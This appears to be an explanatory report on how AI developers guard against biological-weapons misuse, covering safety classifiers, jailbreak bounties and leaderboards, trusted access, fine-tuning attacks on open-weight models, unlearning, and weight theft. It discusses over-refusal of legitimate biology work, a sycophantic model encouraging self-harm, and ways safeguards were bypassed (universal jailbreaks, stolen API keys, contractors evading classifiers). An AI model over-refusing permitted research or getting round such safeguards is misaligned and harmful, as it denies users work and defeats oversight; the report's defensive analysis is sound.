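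Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether language models can choose and operate biological tools. Many of the seven leading models tested scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to pick a tool for a realistic design project. The researchers then had agents operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could operate both, but most were inconsistent and often made mistakes in handling data. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help.

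Closed-weight models frequently refused these tasks or ran into content filters, especially when the work involved viral proteins. This suggests that chatbot safeguards can provide some of the protection that the biological tools lack, because a person has to tell the agent in words what they want. But these safeguards work only while the agent's developer controls the model. Someone could use an open-weight agent instead, and it wouldn't have to be the best available.

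In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into a biological tool to stop AI agents from operating it for non-experts were ineffective against today's agents.

The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends controls at several points. For riskier work, these could include limits on the tools an agent can use, a separate authorisation step, logging and human review. Monitoring also has to cover the agent's code and its use of tools and data, since a single exchange with the user may reveal very little. Chan and colleagues would give agents only the permissions they need, run them in an isolated environment, and require human approval before any step that affects safety. They also want evaluators to test the agent and its tools together, and to check that someone can interrupt the agent.

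All these measures work only if the operator chooses to use them. Someone who runs an open-weight agent and a downloaded tool on a private computer can leave them out. Agents could also weaken managed access. The Frontier Model Forum expects them to become better at approximating restricted tools from published papers, public data and open software, and it wants developers to test for this ability.

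### Tools that are already public

Carter and Butchello expect that some version of a fully published model will probably always be available, so their framework is mainly useful for tools developers have not yet released. How much this limitation matters depends on how quickly older tools become obsolete. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index appeared in the 18 months before the research. If progress continues at that pace, controls on new releases could cover many of the most advanced tools within a few years.

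However, an old model can still serve as a foundation for new ones. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a single family of protein models. Better laboratory data could make such models more capable without any change to the original weights.

When a design comes from a public tool, the main remaining checkpoint is the company that makes the DNA. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can catch some hazardous sequences that AI has reworked, but will need continual updates as design methods improve. Checking a design's records would help less, because a privately run tool need not produce any. A missing record would be suspicious only if most legitimate tools routinely supplied one.

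## How do developers block dangerous use of the models they run?

A company that hosts a language model can step in before, during and after a conversation, which is control that developers of downloadable tools give up. Its most important protection is now the safety classifier, which checks requests and answers in real time. The best classifiers are cheap to run and hard to get past, but some leading companies' safeguards are much weaker than others'. Even a good classifier can't detect a scientist's reasons for asking, so developers have started to vet researchers and restrict them less than other users.

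### Accounts and regions

Hosted services tie each request to an account. Software that connects to a model directly must send an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Some companies, including Anthropic, also refuse to serve certain countries.

These checks are fairly easy to evade. The scientists in Anthropic's five published cases had all got around its regional limits, and the operator of one shared platform returned within days of being banned. Thieves can also use someone else's account, and their requests then seem to the host to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's September 2026 review of misuse describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

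Account checks are more useful once someone is using the service, because they give the host a history of requests to examine and an account to close.

### Trained refusals

The model itself may decline a dangerous request. Developers teach it to do this by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and appropriate refusals. The model then answers many more requests, and people or another AI system rate its answers against a set of rules. Training makes highly rated answers more likely. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities in place.

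A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to answer when it would normally refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), many effective universal jailbreaks are widely known and can overcome the trained refusals of most current models. If refusals were the only safeguard, a person seeking a weapon could get ongoing help fairly easily.

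Anthropic relies mainly on refusals for its weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, because it thinks they could add little to the danger even without safeguards. It bases this partly on a two-day trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, compared with 42% for those who used Sonnet 4 and 25% for those who had only the internet. Even the Opus 4 plans all contained critical failures. But Sonnet 4 noticeably raised scores, so the case for lighter protection depends on how much a somewhat better plan would help in practice.

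### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic protects its stronger models with what it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. If the company changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without collecting real conversations.

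The classifier scores each exchange as it happens, and the system blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier checks the model's answer as well as the user's request, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer.

Developers judge a classifier by how many hazardous exchanges it catches, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how much computing power it adds. As in data filtering, a threshold that catches more also blocks more harmless material. A larger classifier may do better on both counts, but it costs more to run and can slow down every answer. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its system:

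| | First generation (early 2025) | Second generation (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 4.4% of 10,000 artificial attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of human testing |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

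Anthropic tested the two generations differently, so the top row doesn't show how much harder the newer one is to break. In a public challenge in February 2025, participants got past the first generation on all eight test questions within a week, in one case with a universal jailbreak.

The fall in cost comes mostly from checking exchanges in stages. A very small detector monitors the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety document published in August 2025, describes a similar arrangement for biology. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, and a slower model that can reason about the content determines whether the user may see the answer.

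### The nuclear classifier

A company has to know what is dangerous to write rules for a classifier, but governments keep much of that information secret when it concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and build a classifier that separates weapons questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

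In preliminary tests published in August 2025, the classifier labeled about 96% of prompts correctly. It caught nearly 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. These results are promising, but the test used only a few hundred artificial prompts, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.5% from one of 0.005%. That difference matters a lot for a service with millions of users.

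Anthropic's February risk assessment covered only chemical and biological weapons, but the company said it was still working with the Department of Energy to understand the nuclear risk.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations with a model are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, the false-alarm rate Anthropic reports for its newer system. The classifier will catch 9 or 10 malicious conversations and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 flagged conversations will be malicious.

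Catching all 10 would barely change this ratio, because the false alarms come from the huge number of ordinary users. Even a classifier with a tenth as many false alarms would flag about 500 harmless conversations.

A company can accept these odds when it blocks an answer, since only one harmless conversation in 2,000 is affected, but it can't reasonably ban or report people on the same evidence. At ten minutes each, one employee would also need about 21 working weeks to read the flagged conversations. Companies therefore add further automated checks before a person gets involved. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms, staff would have about 50 harmless conversations to read along with the dangerous ones.

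Developers put so much effort into finding universal jailbreaks before attackers do because a person who finds a jailbreak that works will use it again. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries, and a classifier that missed 5% of them at random would almost certainly catch at least one. When an attacker reuses a jailbreak, the misses aren't random, so sending more queries doesn't raise the chance of being caught as much.

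### Searching for weaknesses

Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they report. The researchers try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader judges whether they succeeded. More than 100 people took part in an average month between May 2025 and February 2026. The company also hires investigators to look for jailbreaks and stolen API keys on hidden parts of the internet.

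By February, Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak for these classifiers since introducing the programme in May 2025. This was better than its prediction that one would be available on up to 10–20% of days. Paid researchers and outside testers found some privately, and the company took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, though Anthropic had tested this only to a limited extent.

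This is good evidence that casual attackers will have trouble. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who would have strong reason to keep a discovery secret. Anthropic acknowledges that its investigators may have found no jailbreaks in private forums because they failed to get into the right ones.

Much of this search can now be automated. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had beaten the best human submissions in 23 of 24 comparisons, and tied the other, on the eight questions against three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The company can now find weaknesses much sooner, but this will help only if it also fixes them sooner. Attackers with capable AI models could presumably speed up their own search too.

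A classifier also cannot block anything while it is switched off, as happened for eleven months on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The Next Web describes another failure on those platforms, which Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The company now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

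Anthropic checks that its classifiers are running by regularly sending identical prompts through its own service and Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and verifying that all three block the same content. These checks evidently did not reveal the gap on the contractor platforms.

### How the companies compare

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, but two outside groups have each run the same tests on several companies' models. SecureBio measured how the models respond to plain questions, and the research organisation FAR.AI measured how well the models' safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

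SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents results for 52 models from 10 major developers. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote the test's 542 questions by hand. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone because the information is too dangerous. It should refuse another 149 for the general public but could answer them for verified researchers. It should always answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some are borderline.

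The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the questions it should have refused, while the most cautious refused almost all of them. The models differed much less on the harmless questions, with many answering all of them and the lowest scorer answering 75%. The most cautious models refused more harmless questions, but mostly ones close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio concludes that developers could avoid many of these mistakes by defining more clearly which questions a model should refuse.

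Scores also changed while SecureBio was finishing its paper. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous questions after Google added a service-level check, and it answered as many of the harmless ones as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions than before, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A single test before release can therefore be out of date within weeks.

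BioTIER doesn't yet test jailbreaks, so a high score shows only that a model refuses when someone asks openly. For FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had helped to design. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas. The results are from July 2026:

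| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Not all of these jailbreaks concern weapons of mass destruction. Expert-guided tests produced no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, compared with ten in the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

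The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are encouraging but do not prove that their safeguards are unbreakable. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are more powerful but often more expensive. The people who win Anthropic's bounties can use these methods, and they have found jailbreaks for earlier versions of its classifiers.

FAR.AI uses the same methods to define a minimal standard. To meet it, a company must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing practical help with the dangerous subjects. A model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use and have described publicly, but a model that passes may still be insecure. Someone blocked by one company can try another, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards limits what the others can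 achieve. Timm and colleagues recommend checking requests, the model's reasoning and its answers independently, so that one check can catch what another misses.

### Review, bans and reports

A company can also look for misuse after a conversation ends. Real-time classifiers have to be fast because a user is waiting, but a check on stored conversations can use a larger model and take longer. When Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in May 2025, it planned to use such checks to find jailbreaks that the first classifiers had missed. By February 2026 it had given these checks lower priority because their results had not been useful enough to act on.

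According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic wants to fully automate its investigations of misuse by January 2027, because a sophisticated campaign may be visible only across many users and conversations. This work will begin with possible cyberattacks, but there is no date yet for biology.

An investigation can end with a ban. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards after the five biology cases. A ban may only move the problem to other companies' models, as it did with the platform that began sending them refused requests. Warning those companies could help more, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". OpenAI has said it may notify the police in the most serious cases.

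These policies leave much to the companies' judgement. By comparison, US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. That material is usually illegal in itself and software can often recognise a known image, whereas a conversation about a virus is rarely illegal, and whether it is suspicious may depend on the user's employer or laboratory, which the AI company may not know.

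### Privacy and the need for records

An AI company can review a conversation later only if it has stored it. Many businesses pay for "zero data retention", under which the AI company does not store what they send or receive. Their reasons are often legitimate. For example, a hospital or drug company may have legal duties to protect the information.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this option for its most capable models and began keeping all conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those that reached it through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the conversations, to log every time an employee looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. The records would help it recognise new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms. Nothing changed for people with ordinary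 consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, according to its support pages.

This seems at odds with the company's decision months earlier to give less priority to checking stored conversations. The contractor incident may partly explain the change, although Anthropic has not said so. The company had no log of flagged exchanges, so it could search for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts.

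Business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, and the company partly gave way in September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which should eventually combine the privacy of zero data retention with advanced monitoring. Anthropic will not charge extra for it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim, in August. The 30-day rule still applies to other subscribers who use the most capable models.

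Treating businesses differently is reasonable because the developer usually knows who they are. But an outsider with a stolen API key can send requests through a business account, and an employee can misuse one. Catching such misuse therefore depends largely on whether the new systems can detect a pattern across weeks of requests without anyone keeping the text, and neither company has yet published evidence that they can.

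### Complaints from researchers

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the company extended them to most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained it for the task.

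When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and tells the user. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Claude Opus 5. Wrongly flagging a request does less harm under this system, which lets the company use a much broader classifier.

Anthropic said that its classifiers, including those for cybersecurity, affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists had little reason to be reassured by that average, because the classifiers specifically covered their work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

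Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed its biology classifier that August. The company had expected complaints about the broader version but decided that delaying the model by weeks or months would be worse. To narrow the classifier, staff rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, generated new training examples and retrained it. They then checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

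Most of the benefit went to doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Fable 5 still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Better rules can't entirely solve this problem, because legitimate research often involves dangerous material. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

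### Trusted access for scientists

When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a developer can look at who is making it. Trusted-access programmes are a form of managed access in which the developer checks users and then relaxes the classifiers for those it approves. OpenAI announced one for life-science researchers in 2025.

Anthropic began by granting individual exemptions from these classifiers. By February 2026, it had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. It also offered models without the classifiers to people with security clearances on the US government's secret networks. Employees vetted applicants by hand. Since November 2025, a large organisation has had to show which of its staff need an exemption. Previously, everyone in the organisation would have received one. Anthropic also considers whether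 the organisation's work could itself increase the risk of harm.

Fable 5's broader classifiers made such exceptions much more important, because ordinary biologists now needed them too. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme the company is setting up with the US government to give life science professionals access to its most capable class of models, and says the first participants have enrolled. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

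Scientists outside these programmes must use a weaker model for much of their work. Exempt users become attractive targets, because an attacker who steals one of their API keys doesn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic sets security requirements for exempt customers, monitors how they use its models and searches for leaked keys. It considers abuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible", and says its vetting will have to keep improving as it grants more exemptions.

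## What protection survives when a model's weights are published?

Very little of a hosted model's protection survives once its developer publishes the weights. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* found that knowledge a model never learned is harder to restore, but attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have mostly failed in independent tests. The developer therefore has to make the important safety decisions before release. Those decisions are becoming more urgent because the best open-weight models now trail the best publicly available hosted models by only about four to eight months.

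### What the developer gives up

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models for the British government. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025, an update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that people were downloading over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI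 could publish a safer replacement, but the old copies would keep working.

Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These cases don't involve weapons of mass destruction, but they show that a published model's safeguards often don't last.

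In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals hold up in 21 open-weight models after nine kinds of modification, some hostile and some resembling ordinary customisation. They tried 40 variations of each kind and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help. They counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. Most of the models were small, and the score covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show how much any of them could help with a weapon.

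Outsiders can still trace published models to a limited extent. Researchers can sometimes identify the original model behind a modified version from the weights alone, and developers can build identifying marks into the weights. These methods could help sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, which Casper and colleagues say can struggle to find models that break their rules. Neither method helps with copies on private computers.

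### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A model that no longer refuses requests can still help only with information it learned in training or can look up. Developers have therefore tried unlearning, or training a finished model to remove particular knowledge. Researchers first proposed it in 2015 as a way to remove the influence of certain training data without retraining the whole model, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). By 2024, they were applying it to knowledge related to weapons.

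The developer typically prepares two collections of text, one about the subject to remove and one representing everything the model should keep. Further training makes the model perform worse on the first while maintaining its performance on the second. This costs far less than pre-training a new model on filtered data, and the developer can do it after discovering a problem.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep attackers from undoing a model's refusals or restoring knowledge it has unlearned. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, checks how much of the unwanted behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

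Researchers test durability as they do for filtered models, by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the dangerous ability. If the protected model regains the ability much faster than a model that never learned the subject can gain it, the protected model probably still had some of the knowledge.

Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers tested the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable and fluent.

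The inventors of a defence may test it against only a few attacks, and a defence that stops one attack can fail against a slightly different one. Studies also measure resistance in different units, such as training steps, amounts of text or computing power, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built their test partly to fix this. Most of the defended models they tested used weights published by the defences' inventors, so those models' failures weren't caused by a poor imitation of the original method.

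Knowledge returns because unlearning usually hides it instead of erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research concluding that current methods are not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. In one example, a very small amount of further training on unrelated material restored most of the hazardous ability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds that unlearned models often reveal the supposedly forgotten information when someone asks in a different way, even without further training.

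Unlearning can also damage abilities it was supposed to preserve. The survey describes models that learned to perform badly in response to words from the forbidden subject, so they gave worse answers to harmless questions containing those words. This would be a serious flaw in a model for doctors or biologists.

Researchers are still developing new methods, such as the one in *RepSelect* (2026), which is designed to withstand fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest starting tamper-resistant training during pre-training and using a wider range of simulated attacks, but they think there may be fundamental limits to how much knowledge anyone can remove afterwards. Defences have often failed under independent testing, so developers shouldn't rely on a new one until other people have tried to break it.

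Even a large improvement in resistance to fine-tuning might not be enough. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be harder for an attacker, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. If it is a large obstacle, restricting hazardous data would protect open-weight models too.

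Filtering the training data avoids the main weakness of unlearning, but only if the filter is thorough. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific field is more durable than removing a niche topic within it.

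A filtered or unlearned model can also look up information with a search tool. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for technical answers, so a model without knowledge of a subject may search poorly. Casper and colleagues say nobody has tested this directly in large models. If it is true, removing knowledge would still offer some protection for models connected to the internet.

### Testing the worst case before release

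Many developers test an open-weight model only in the form they intend to release, with its refusals in place. A good score on a refusal test such as *BioTIER* is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after someone modifies it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The model card also examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

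*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a deliberately modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The modified model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well on SecureBio's. It matched or slightly outperformed the other open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

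Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the test may also have understated the risk, because it used the training methods of 2025, and people can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. A developer can't make up for this later with new safeguards, so it needs a wide safety margin at release.

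Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Some developers publish other assessments. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers public tests of biological knowledge and private tests that more closely resemble actual misuse, and concludes that releasing this coding model openly was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. In November 2026, Reflection compared the biological abilities of its Beam model with those of twelve other open models and rated Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited".

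### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer that offers a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while it still controls the only copy. Governments can also use that time to test the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

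In August, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

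*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques overcame the stronger safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cyberattack tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing hosted models, so independent confirmation would be useful. But anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so they don't need these techniques.

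A short delay is probably more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. Software companies can fix some flaws within two weeks, but a government can't develop a vaccine or stockpile protective equipment that quickly.

Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing only part of a model. A developer could keep some of the weights on its own server, so that users can't run the model without connecting to that server. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing weights. A developer could also encrypt the model, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

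The strictest option is to keep the weights private if a model exceeds a set level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's High threshold was such a test for gpt-oss, although the company says it also considered other factors. The published assessments of gpt-oss, Code World Model and Beam all found the risk acceptable, so they don't show whether a commercial developer would withhold a finished model. A company that withheld one might never announce it.

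### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually express the gap as the time since a hosted model with similar ability came out:

| Open-weight model | Ability | Evaluator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

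The DeepSeek figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the GLM-5.3 figure comes from Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. But UK AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

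None of these figures measures biology on its own, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to other subjects. The closest to a biological comparison is a test of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

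CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.5% on difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 stronger protections because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. The five-point gap is too small to give much confidence that GLM-5.2 couldn't provide the same help, though the scores don't show that it could.

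### Do the Chinese models have safeguards at all?

Some protection survives, though outside testers disagree about how much it achieves. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers with the trained refusals intact, the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI, by contrast, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given.

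The type of request may explain the difference. In CAISI's cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but complied with every attack-development task. It may also recognise a suspicious biology question more easily than a research task that could be misused. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that outside researchers got past the protections of another model, Moonshot's Kimi.

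CAISI's biology test did not check accuracy, so a detailed answer could still be wrong. But CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI left the model's refusals in place. Better refusals would mainly help against people who use the model through a hosted service or don't know how to change it.

### The argument over added risk

Open weights have considerable benefits. Universities can examine a model's inner workings, which some safety research requires. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an AI company, and a business can rely on one without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long cybersecurity test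 cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open.

Another argument for publishing weights is competition. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If American companies published nothing, many users would presumably choose Chinese models, and American developers would have less influence over those users' safeguards.

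The main safety argument for publishing weights is that a new release adds little danger when similar models are already public. This was an important part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most biology tests, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied an attacker very little.

Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a large one. If each of ten successive models helps an attacker 5% more than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model helps 63% more than the model they started from. The models that developers use for comparison have already changed this way. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. By November 2026, Reflection was comparing Beam with gpt-oss, as well as the much newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

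A single developer may be right that withholding its model would change little, even while all developers together are steadily increasing the risk. A fixed limit on dangerous ability addresses this problem better than a comparison with the latest releases, and OpenAI used both. But a fixed limit becomes harder to defend once a competitor has published a model that exceeds it, because the cautious company then loses customers without preventing anyone from obtaining that ability.

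The argument that attackers could already download an equivalent model is also much weaker for the most capable open model. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably that model when it came out, in which case attackers had no equivalent to download. The developer of the leading open model has the most influence over what becomes public, so it has the strongest reason to filter its training data and test for the worst case before release.

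## How well are unpublished models protected against theft?

The leading AI companies have built their defences to keep criminals away from unpublished weights, but Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer can reliably stop the most capable state hackers. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reaching the top level would take years and change how the companies work. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary access, without stealing anything from the developer's servers.

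### What a thief would gain

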